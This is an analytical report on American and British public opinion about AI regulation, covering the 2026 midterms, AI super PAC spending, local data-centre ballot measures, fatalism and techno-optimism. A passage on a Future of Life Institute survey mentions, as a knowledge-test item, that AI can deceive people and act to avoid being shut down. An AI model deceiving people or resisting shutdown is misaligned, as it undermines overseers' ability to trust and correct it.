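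It is hard to separate any of this from a good year for Democrats. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were "boosters" on the magazine's AI scorecard. The Republicans who won may have been boosters just as often, so Newsweek would have to compare the two groups to show that being a booster hurt candidates. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on the magazine's five-point scale of support for data centres, and Democrats averaged 1.97, so any election that went badly for Republicans would remove many supporters of data centres.

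Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, concludes that they did matter, but it also reports evidence against this. Democrats who led with data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that the subject no longer set Democrats apart because so many Republicans had also turned against data centres. Or Democrats may have used these advertisements mostly in seats that were harder to win.

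### What the money bought

Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

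The contest closest to a vote on AI safety was the June Democratic primary for the House in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future, an industry-funded group, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner also favours AI safety laws, so the result can't show how many voters cared about the issue.

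In the general election, the most Leading the Future's groups spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Graham in South Carolina. Most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network had backed them, which again looks more like the result of a national swing than of voters' opinion of AI regulation.

Larger totals in the press can mislead. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs in the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. Most of the super PACs' money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Super PACs also back candidates who are sure to win, so that they can boast of a high success rate and frighten legislators. White argues that losing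 the competitive races weakens that threat. If so, the election may make it easier for politicians to support AI rules, even if few people voted with AI in mind.

In an AI Policy Institute poll, only 16% of likely voters supported Leading the Future's main aim, which the poll worded as barring states from regulating AI. But half would let states regulate it only until Congress passes a law, so many people might accept a national law if it contained real rules.

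### Data centres: safety, bills or land?

Local votes on data centres are the clearest case of concern about AI turning into political demand. In February 2026, the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for a data centre. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. Although the developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, about 80% of voters voted to overturn the rezoning in November.

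Lundry counted 47 local measures on data centres in ten states that day, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. About 260,000 people voted, and 73% chose the restrictive side. Other tallies have 41 measures and 40 wins. These places are not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry. But CBS found that 76% of voters nationally would oppose a data centre in their community.

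The average vote for restrictions varied with what the ballot asked.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning procedure that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

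The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set financial conditions for data centres that wanted a tax break, and 87% approved it. The only measure to fail was in Harwood, North Dakota. It would have made large industrial projects go through an independent review and a public hearing before the town could approve them, and about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted turned it down.

The last row of the table should worry supporters of AI safety laws. A law that makes companies test their systems and report accidents sets procedures, so it is closer to the Harwood rule than to a ban on a nearby data centre. But five votes in small places are weak evidence, and some voters may not have realised that those measures concerned data centres.

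People's stated objections to data centres are mostly about local effects. TrueDot found that higher electricity bills were the top worry, chosen by 23%, followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the electricity grid (15%) and water use (13%). When University of Massachusetts pollsters asked people in August to explain their opposition in their own words, environmental damage came up in 28% of answers and quality of life in 15%, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists similar complaints about water, power, noise and land.

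Opposition to data centres also grows as they get closer to home, which fits worry about local effects better than worry about AI safety. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres nationally, they split 40% to 40%. Opposition rose to 52% for data centres in New Jersey and 65% for those in the voters' own town. People who mainly feared losing control of AI would care little about where the data centres were.

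One result points the other way. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% of likely voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them without AI-specific rules. When the alternative was to allow data centres whose AI systems had to follow rules on safety, security and transparency, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the alternative. Those rules would not lower electricity bills, so people who objected only on financial or environmental grounds should still have supported the ban. But the package also included job protections such as retraining, and a survey about AI safety prompts respondents to think about the subject. Some may also have taken the rules as a sign that someone responsible was in charge.

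A wish for control may link the two concerns. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves. Many people may similarly call AI "too fast" because nobody seems to be in charge of it.

The local votes also spared people from having to weigh AI against other issues, which reduces its influence in national elections. A Republican in Ohio could vote for Husted and against a data centre on the same day, without ranking one above the other. AI safety wasn't a separate question on the ballot, so someone who wanted tests for powerful systems had to find a candidate who agreed, then weigh that against taxes, abortion and everything else. Politicians could also answer much of the anger about data centres by making companies pay for their own electricity, which wouldn't make AI systems safer.

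### Is the support soft?

Sceptics can object that most of these answers mean little because most people haven't thought about AI regulation, make up an opinion when a pollster calls, and would drop it after hearing the other side. Some evidence supports this. Americans score close to what guessing would produce on factual questions about AI, and in TrueDot's experiment, changing only the wording moved an answer by 24 points.

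If people were inventing their answers each time, however, they would often give a different answer a few months later. In Annenberg's panel, people's views in spring of AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 with their views in summer, which is too high for most of the answers to have been invented. The panel's published correlations don't cover regulation, so this is indirect evidence about support for rules.

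Different pollsters have also found similar opinions at different times. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, within a point of Pew's figure from February. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected more harm than good from AI in their daily lives, two points fewer than in March. These repeated results make it unlikely that the majorities came from one odd sample or one loaded questionnaire. Individuals may still have changed their minds, because the totals stay the same if equal numbers switch in each direction.

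Support for regulation does not appear to depend on ignorance of AI either. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, people who knew more about AI supported regulation more, as did people with more education. In Navigator's poll, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, close to the share among all respondents. But Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others, so a better-informed public might want somewhat milder rules.

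Public support for regulation in general thus seems fairly stable, while opinions on particular measures are much easier to change. Voters who chose a ban in one question and standards in the next probably wanted somebody to restrain AI companies but had no settled view on how.

Nobody has yet tested whether support would survive a long campaign against a particular bill, with advertisements about lost jobs and Chinese competitors. Supporters may also do less than they say they will. In an experiment described later, fewer people signed a petition on AI than had said they would. Even a voter who puts AI first may not know whom to vote for, because few Americans think either party handles it better. Others may stay quiet because they think they can't affect how AI develops.

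## Fatalism: the belief that AI cannot be steered

Fatalism about AI is the belief that no one can change its course. People who believe this may do nothing to get safety rules for AI, even if they want them. Fatalism is easy to confuse with pessimism (expecting AI to turn out badly), cynicism (thinking the people in charge are out for themselves), and resignation (having stopped trying to change anything).

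### Four beliefs that polls confuse

Polls also tend to blur four different beliefs that could each count as fatalism. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Belief | Someone who holds it | How it differs from a similar attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will build powerful AI whatever anyone does | A surgeon is sure that superhuman AI is coming and looks forward to the cures | She isn't a pessimist, because she expects good results |
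| AI will do harm whatever anyone does | A teacher doubts that any law could make AI safe, but campaigns for one because giving up feels wrong | He isn't resigned, because he is still trying |
| My own action makes no difference | A bus driver thinks Congress wants to control AI and could, but that one letter won't matter | She isn't a cynic, because she trusts politicians' motives |
| Government can't or won't act | A shopkeeper thinks senators don't understand AI well enough to regulate it, but expects companies to make it safe | He isn't a pessimist, because he expects things to go well |

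These beliefs should affect people's politics differently. The surgeon will think a ban is pointless, but she can consistently want tests for superhuman AI, just as drivers take cars for granted and still want someone to inspect the brakes. The teacher's belief undermines the case for any rule. The bus driver may tell a pollster she supports a law but never write to anyone about it. It also matters whether people think government is unable to act or unwilling, because voters can replace unwilling politicians. That is harder for the 39% who trust neither party on AI, whom a later section discusses.

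The argument that fatalism lowers demand for AI rules has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people believe that AI can't be steered.
2. People don't back measures they think are futile.
3. So these people won't back AI regulation.

Polls provide less evidence for the first premise than they seem to, and most of them fit badly with the second.

### Expecting superhuman AI and opposing it

The most detailed American figures come from a survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025, sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation of advanced AI. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read two definitions. Expert-level AI meant systems that pursue complex goals on their own and match skilled professionals in many kinds of work, such as running a research project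 or treating patients. Superhuman AI meant systems that far surpass the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, including designing better AI.

| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expect it to be developed | 75% | 67% |
| Expect something to prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Not sure | 10% | 11% |
| Say nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Say nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |

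Since 67% expected superhuman AI and 64% wanted it banned or held back until proven safe, at least 31% of adults must have held both views. The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, reports in its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Only 12% opposed strong regulation, and 5% wanted companies to develop the technology as quickly as possible.

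But people can expect something without thinking it is unstoppable. Someone may predict that companies will build superhuman AI because the government isn't stopping them, and still believe the government could stop them. About half of respondents expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards, which is a prediction about what companies and politicians will choose to do. The definitions also told respondents that several companies were working on these systems, which probably raised the share who expected them.

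The survey also did not measure how many people think harm is inevitable. Two-thirds of respondents put the chance that advanced AI would significantly harm humanity above 60%, but the question was about AI developed without proper safeguards, a wording that implies safeguards could help.

In the survey, the groups that most expected superhuman AI were also the most in favor of limiting it. If expecting it made people give up on controlling it, the pattern should have been the reverse. Among the quarter of respondents who scored highest on a test of knowledge about what AI can already do, 77% expected superhuman AI and 72% wanted it banned or held back, compared with 54% and 49% of the lowest scorers. People who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were unusually likely both to think something would prevent superhuman AI (36%) and to support unrestricted development (46%).

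These comparisons are suggestive at best. The test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects awareness of AI's dangers. Respondents also rated each approach to development separately, and some seem to have supported almost all of them. Among people who work on AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

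The dates people gave are puzzling too. Almost half (49%) expected expert-level AI within two years. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, a 2023 American survey, found median guesses of two years for artificial general intelligence and five for superintelligence, excluding people who said it would never happen. The public forecasts for software tasks and working hours were much slower. Perhaps people give earlier dates for an abstract label than for a concrete task, particularly if today's chatbots already seem expert to them. Many people who thought superhuman AI was only a few years away still wanted to restrict it.

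### Wanting action from a government they doubt

When pollsters ask about efficacy, the belief that an action would make a difference, they most often ask about confidence in government. Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,005 registered voters in late January and found that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had some or a great deal. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) notes that 39% were confident in 2023. The three-point drop is small enough to be chance, though Draeger concludes that doubt is growing.

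Despite those doubts, voters still wanted the government to act on AI. In a Fox News poll four months later, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

Many of the doubters probably had the current administration in mind. In the January poll, confidence was highest among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement (57%) and Republican men (55%). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a reversal since Trump returned to office. If Democrats thought no government could regulate AI, their confidence shouldn't depend on who is president. Although Democrats have less confidence in the government to regulate AI, they are more likely than Republicans to say in Annenberg's surveys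 that it has done too little.

Those surveys also showed that pessimists want more regulation than optimists do, though a few pessimists want less. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), which covers the spring survey, 12% of people who expected AI's effect to be very negative said the government had done too much, twice the share among those who expected a somewhat negative effect. Some of that 12% may think government only makes things worse.

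Britain has the same combination of distrust and demand. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a philanthropically funded survey of 2,911 adults from December 2025, in which 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. At least 65% must therefore have held both views. Stone sorted respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI. In the two most politically volatile groups, only 10% and 3% trusted the government to control AI, yet at least 94% of each group wanted stronger laws. However, the survey offered voluntary industry guidelines as the alternative, so even someone with little faith in laws might have preferred laws to guidelines.

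One of Stone's focus group participants, a policy researcher called Chioma, explained how someone can hold both views. She argued that only governments can make rules, so people must demand that government become capable of making them, "not that we give up on rules because we've given up on government." Stone concludes that the British think their government is competent enough to act but too influenced by the technology industry. The focus groups support this, but the survey covered only the government's ability, so it can't show how many people think the government is able but unwilling to act.

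Cynicism about AI companies is also common. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a self-funded June survey of 1,690 adults. When asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% said the main aim was to benefit the companies and 9% said it was to protect the public. Another 15% saw an equal mix of both, and 33% were unsure. The option that 43% chose mentioned companies shaping rules in their own favour, which may have made it more persuasive.

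In the same survey, 89% supported making companies publish safety test results, 89% supported independent review before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Respondents apparently had no neutral option, so these figures include some people with weak opinions. Still, cynicism about companies seems compatible with wanting rules for them, and is a good reason to want somebody else to write those rules. It might reduce support for a law that AI companies openly endorse, but Verasight did not test this.

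### What trust predicts

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, tested whether people who doubt the government are less likely to support regulation, which polls can't show by reporting two majorities side by side. They used answers from 1,099 American adults in the 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. To measure confidence in government, they averaged answers to three questions: how far people trusted governments on AI, whether they thought governments had the power to regulate its development, and whether governments could enforce the rules effectively. They then compared this score with support for slowing AI down and for banning certain kinds, including AI smarter than humans.

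Confidence that governments could control AI had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (about −0.05) or for bans (about −0.01). People without this confidence were therefore about as likely to want limits as people who had it. This is the most direct evidence against the second premise, that people don't back measures they think are futile.

A link does appear once other attitudes are held constant. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and people who trust those see less need for limits, so the two tendencies cancel out. Bullock and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates how one thing varies with another among people who are alike in other measured respects. Among people with similar backgrounds and equal trust in companies and AI, a rise of one standard deviation in confidence in government went with a rise of 0.23 standard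 deviations in support for slowing AI. A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, and for this support it was 1.56 points on a seven-point scale, so the difference comes to

0.23 × 1.56 ≈ 0.36 points.

The link between faith in the regulator and support for limits on AI shrinks to about 0.25 points among people who see AI as equally risky. One standard deviation more perceived risk goes with about 0.76 points more support, so perceived risk predicts support much better than faith in the regulator does.

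When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trusting governments, the 0.23 figure fell to 0.09. This suggests that believing governments have the power to regulate AI matters more than trusting them in general. By contrast, people with one standard deviation more trust in companies showed 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI and 0.11 less for bans, although the link with bans disappeared once the analysis included perceived risk.

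A campaign that convinced people that governments can regulate AI might therefore raise support a little, provided it didn't also make them trust the companies more. But these are correlations from a single survey in 2023, and people who already want regulation may come to believe it would work because they want it.

### Why support might survive when action does not

It may seem odd to support a rule you expect to fail, but it can be quite sensible. Suppose a voter thinks a testing law has a 10% chance of preventing a disaster. The law is still worth having if the disaster would be more than ten times as bad as the law's costs. In general, a measure is worthwhile when

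*p* × *B* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that it works, *B* is the benefit if it does and *C* is the cost. For a pollster's question, the cost to the voter is close to nothing.

Writing to a senator takes perhaps an hour, and *p* is now the tiny chance that this one letter makes the difference. Someone who feels powerless can therefore support a law and reasonably do nothing to help pass it. This calculation leaves out people who write because they think it is right, like the teacher in the table, who campaigns for that reason. But it suggests that fatalism could greatly reduce political demand while barely affecting policy support, and ordinary polls would miss this.

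Climate research gives the second premise more support than the AI polls do. In the meta-analysis by Bergquist and colleagues, people who thought a climate policy would be effective were much more likely to support it. Bullock and colleagues also cite several studies in which people who trust their government are more willing to accept environmental taxes and regulations. The results may differ because a fuel tax visibly costs people money, so they have a reason to ask whether it will work, while most AI rules sound free to poll respondents. If so, doubts about government could matter more once a proposed AI law had an obvious price.

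These climate findings are also about what people support. They don't show whether people who think climate change is beyond control vote or protest less than equally worried people who don't, so it remains unclear whether fatalism reduces action more than it reduces support.

Direct evidence on AI is even thinner, because surveys rarely ask people whether they could influence it themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. It calls it essential to understand whether people feel they influence AI's development, but its published results include no question about this. The closest item is a statement that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", with which 42% agreed and 33% disagreed. But a person could be sure that humans control these systems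 and still feel no influence over those humans.

Some evidence from Britain suggests that distrustful people still vote. Stone found that supporters of regulation were more likely to vote than its opponents, and that people leaving the governing Labour Party were more worried about AI than those staying. Former Labour supporters who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, while those who didn't tended to move to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. But only a low single-digit percentage named AI as a top issue, so general distrust of government probably explains more of this movement than views on AI do.

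Stone's largest group, about a quarter of the public, comes closest to resignation. Two-thirds of its members are 55 or over, 83% are concerned about AI and only 31% have used it. Jeff, a retiree whom Stone uses to illustrate this outlook, said, "I'm glad I'm the age I am now". Yet 40% of the group intended to vote for Reform UK, so although its members may feel that AI is beyond them, they haven't given up on politics.

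### The language of inevitability

Politicians and executives often describe AI as unstoppable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) identifies this as one of three ideas that industry witnesses repeatedly put forward, and senators took up, in six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, testified that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that society has time to adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach objects that this contrast leaves out the option of not building it.

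The speakers made different claims. Dally argued partly that published algorithms are available to everyone, which is true but doesn't mean that nobody can restrict the next generation of systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules. He was predicting that people would be unwilling to stop, which is compatible with wanting rules. Leach takes the quotation as evidence that Blumenthal had ruled out shaping AI's development in any meaningful way, but it doesn't show that.

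Leach also points out that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation could stall it. Both claims can be true if the witnesses mean that somebody will build powerful AI whatever happens, but American companies could lose the race. In that case, they are calling only the technology inevitable, and the United States still has a choice about its own companies.

The study is openly critical of the industry and selects representative quotations without counting how common such statements were. It can't show that senators learned this language from the witnesses. Senator Booker, for instance, spoke of the genie in the first hearing, before Dally, a witness, did in the third. Leach also didn't study whether such talk reaches voters or changes their minds.

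Ordinary people who say they are powerless over AI often mean that others are in charge. The Independent Center's *What Does Main Street Really Think About AI?* (2026) reports video answers that 15 politically independent Americans gave in March. Almost all thought politicians, regulators and technology executives were making decisions about AI without people like them in mind. Mercedes, a 29-year-old from Ohio, thought they were "playing by and for the insiders". Kyle, 28, from Virginia, also thought insiders were shaping the decisions, but he wanted ordinary people to have a stronger voice, which suggests he thought the decisions could go differently.

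Rochel, a 21-year-old from New York, came closer to fatalism, worrying that "we will no longer be able to control it". But Rochel was also one of only two participants who wanted AI substantially curtailed or shut down. The most common request in the group was for labels on AI-generated content. By asking what participants would want one policymaker to do, the interviewers assumed that a policymaker could do something, so a true fatalist might have struggled to answer. Nobody over 42 took part, so the interviews also can't show how older people talk about whether AI can be controlled.

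### An untested cause

The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates, recommends distinguishing AI from human thinking because this "reduces fatalism and fear". The main evidence is that people in focus groups and interviews seemed reassured to hear that AI isn't conscious. In survey experiments, FrameWorks also asked separately whether government, companies and society as a whole could reduce bias in AI. But someone may think bias is fixable and still believe that nobody can stop superhuman AI. The messages in those experiments explained AI or called for better rules, and none was designed to make people believe that AI is inevitable.

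The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment in which people read forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), earlier dates made respondents slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. This is some evidence against the claim that convincing people AI is close will make them demand more from government. It is weak evidence about fatalism, because the forecasts differed only in when AI would arrive, not in whether anyone could prevent it. Safety nets also help people cope with AI rather than control it.

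*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, found that people supported AI less after reading a text that presented it as a Pandora's box than after reading one that presented it as social progress. In the myth, terrible evils escape from the box and nobody can put them back. The image suggests both harm and a loss of control, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

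No known randomized experiment has tested whether telling people that AI is inevitable lowers their support for regulation, so the claim that fatalism reduces demand for AI rules is untested. A good test would describe the same dangers to everyone, tell one group that nobody can stop AI and another that governments have controlled dangerous technologies before, and ask both whether they support mandatory testing of AI as well as bans. It would also give participants the chance to do something that takes effort, such as writing to their representative. If the group told that nobody can stop AI supported testing just as strongly but wrote to their representatives far less often, polls would be overstating how much pressure politicians can expect from fatalists.

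## Techno-optimism and support for regulation

Techno-optimism is the expectation that new technology will, on balance, improve life and solve the problems it causes. Unlike fatalists, who may doubt that rules for AI can work, techno-optimists may doubt that the rules are needed. If so, each AI success in medicine or science could weaken support for safety laws.

Pollsters can easily mistake other attitudes for techno-optimism. A translator might expect AI to cure diseases and improve most people's lives, even though it has taken much of her work and she refuses to use it. Her brother might use a chatbot every day, enjoy it and expect it to raise his pay, but think society will be worse off. She is the techno-optimist, yet pollsters who asked about use, enjoyment or personal gain would count only him as keen on AI. Either of them could support or oppose regulation. She might want strict tests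 for medical AI, and he might want the government to leave chatbots alone.

Real surveys also show a gap between use and enthusiasm. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports a survey by Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Nearly two-thirds of Americans used AI at least weekly, but only 40% were simply excited about it, while 23% were concerned and 35% felt both.

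### Why an optimist might want rules

Optimists might oppose regulation because they expect AI to do little harm that a safety law could prevent, and to bring large benefits that a law could delay. Or they might support regulation because they want rules to secure those benefits.

Some arithmetic shows where these views part. Let *B* be the benefit a person expects from AI, and *H* the direct harm of a disaster that would also wipe out the benefit. A safety law lowers the chance of that disaster by *d*, but the delay it causes costs a share *s* of the benefit. The law is worth having if

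*d* × (*B* + *H*) > *s* × *B*.

Suppose the law lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points (*d*) and reduces the benefit by 2% (*s*). With *B* at 100 and *H* at 50, it prevents an expected loss of 7.5 and gives up 2 in benefit. If a person expects twice the benefit, it prevents a loss of 12.5 and gives up 4, so the law is worth more to them because they have more to lose from a disaster. When *d* is smaller than *s*, expecting a greater benefit can make the law worth less. Someone who is sure that AI will solve the problems it causes will put *d* close to zero, and will therefore think the law only reduces the benefit. Support for the law therefore depends less on how good people expect AI to be than on whether they think it could go badly wrong and whether a law would help.

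Many people who are hopeful about AI also expect it to cause problems. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. But 70% agreed that it would have harmful unintended outcomes, so at least a third of the hopeful group must have agreed with that too. Some of them may still trust later technology to repair the damage, but the survey's published results don't cover this.

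### What optimists tell pollsters

The share of optimists depends heavily on the question. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* presents early-2026 polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm that also tests which messages win support for Democrats. When asked about the "future development" of AI, 44% of Americans were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. When asked about AI's long-term impact on society, only 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, with 29% unsure. Pew similarly found that 16% expected a positive effect on society. A person can be confident that AI will keep developing without thinking society will benefit, so the question about society comes closer to measuring techno-optimism.

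On the first question, optimism fell slightly with age, from 47% of adults under 35 to 41% of those aged 65 and over. In the oldest group, slightly more people were pessimistic (44%) than optimistic. This conflicts with the probability-based surveys in which older people were less pessimistic than the young, but the questions differed, and Blue Rose used online panels.

Blue Rose also found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, while 26% thought the pace was right and 2% too slow. The firm did not publish optimists' answers separately, so its results don't show how many of them want AI to slow down. The 44% who were hopeful about AI's development and the 57% who thought it was moving too fast could overlap by as little as 1% of the public. In answer to another question, 69% thought AI would be mostly harmful if it became more intelligent than humans. If the same people answered this question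 and the one about hope, at least 13% of Americans, or nearly a third of the optimists, were hopeful about AI's development but expected harm from a version smarter than humans. They could consistently want limits on that version but not on other AI.

The best evidence that optimists want less regulation comes from a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which the most optimistic respondents were about half as likely as the most pessimistic to say the government had done too little about AI. Respondents' own use of AI made much less difference. Navigator also found that a majority of frequent AI users wanted more regulation.

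Republicans now have more confidence in AI than Democrats do, yet Rutgers found that 57% of Republicans want strict regulation, only 5 points fewer than Democrats. The small gap suggests that confidence in AI doesn't decide people's views on regulation. This is only a rough test, because the parties differ in much else, including how they feel about the current government.

### Whether to have rules, and how strict

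*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) helps explain why optimism seems to matter a great deal in one poll and very little in another. It analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the German government's press office commissioned in June 2023. The analysis used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link survey answers that help predict one another. The probabilities for each answer depend only on the answers whose arrows lead into it. Software searched for the arrows that best fitted the data without making the diagram too complicated. The researchers repeated this search on 2,000 resampled versions of the survey and kept the arrows that recurred often enough.

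With the finished network, a researcher can enter one answer, such as "strongly agrees that AI will make everyday life easier", and see how the probability of every other answer changes. This shows which opinions go together and which other opinions connect them. It can't show that one opinion causes another, because everyone answered the survey only once and the researchers decided some of the arrows' directions in advance. For example, they ruled out any arrow from an opinion about AI to a person's age or vote.

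Around 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. The belief that AI would make life easier strongly predicted whether they saw AI as an opportunity. Among those who strongly agreed, 68% did, compared with 15% of those who strongly disagreed. But this belief had almost no connection with wanting legal requirements, and explained 0.0% of the variation in support for them, according to Cremaschi and colleagues. Support for legal requirements was more closely connected to people's opinion of the European Union's planned AI Act. It was 73% among those who thought the Act too strict and 93% among those who thought it not strict enough.

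The study appears to overstate how much that opinion explains. It defines the share as

Var(E(*Y* | *X*)) / Var(*Y*),

which is how much average support varies between groups with different opinions of the Act, divided by the total variation in support. The published figure is 32.9%. The study's own probability tables, however, give 0.0040 / 0.0897, or about 4.5%. The zero for optimism still looks right, since the same tables imply that support was close to 90% among both the most and the least hopeful. But the network evidently explains little about who the opponents are, and with so few of them there was not much variation to explain.

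People who were more optimistic about AI were less likely to want stricter rules. Among those who strongly disagreed that AI would make life easier, 39% thought the European rules were not strict enough, compared with 26% of those who strongly agreed. Only 23% had heard of the rules before, so many people must have known almost nothing about what they were judging. Still, this pattern could reconcile the German result with Annenberg's, because optimists and pessimists may agree that AI needs rules but disagree about how strict they should be. The Germans were asked whether there should be any legal requirements, while the Americans were asked whether their government had done enough.

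### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Optimists differ from pessimists in many ways besides their optimism, so surveys can't show what would happen if the same people became more hopeful. An experiment can come closer. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports one from July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They all improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing arguments and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged a random 504 to use ChatGPT for this and told the other 537 not to. The whole survey took about 28 minutes.

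People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think AI would benefit them or do more good than harm. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs, but they were more supportive of government training for everyone who wants new skills.

This is good evidence that using AI can make people both more hopeful about it and less supportive of limits on it, but the hope may not have caused the drop in support. When participants wrote about AI and work in their own words, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly more about what AI can't do and slightly less about job losses. Some may have wanted fewer limits because the tool seemed less powerful than they had feared. Someone who spent half an hour with one of today's AI agents might form a different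 impression.

The sample was also unusual. Everyone had an account, but 23% never used it and only 30% used it weekly. The researchers later narrowed their claims. The working paper reported that the ChatGPT group placed themselves further to the left, and found weaker evidence that they were more supportive of unemployment benefits. The abstract of the published version, by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025), mentions only stronger support for "activating" policies, which help people find or keep work.

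University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) found that, on average, participants who had used ChatGPT wanted fewer limits on AI itself but more help for workers. The researchers think these participants expected to gain from AI but worried about others who might lose. The researchers also caution that people may feel more at risk themselves as employers adopt more powerful systems.

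### Good and bad news about energy

Giving people good news about AI is a more direct way to make them optimistic. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested this with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI can save energy in buildings and help monitor the environment, others read that training and running AI uses huge amounts of electricity and causes carbon emissions, and a control group read nothing. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist, which made little difference.

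The texts had a large effect on beliefs and a smaller one on policy views. On a scale from −100 (AI will affect the environment negatively) to 100 (positively), the control group averaged 8.5. The good news raised the average by 20.5 points, and the bad news lowered it by 29.4.

| Measure, from −100 to 100 | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
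| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

According to the abstract, good news lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers had predicted the fall and used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction and so makes statistical significance easier to reach. Even so, the probability of a fall this large arising by chance was 6.9%, above the usual 5% limit. The rise in support after bad news was significant on the same test, with a probability of 2.7%.

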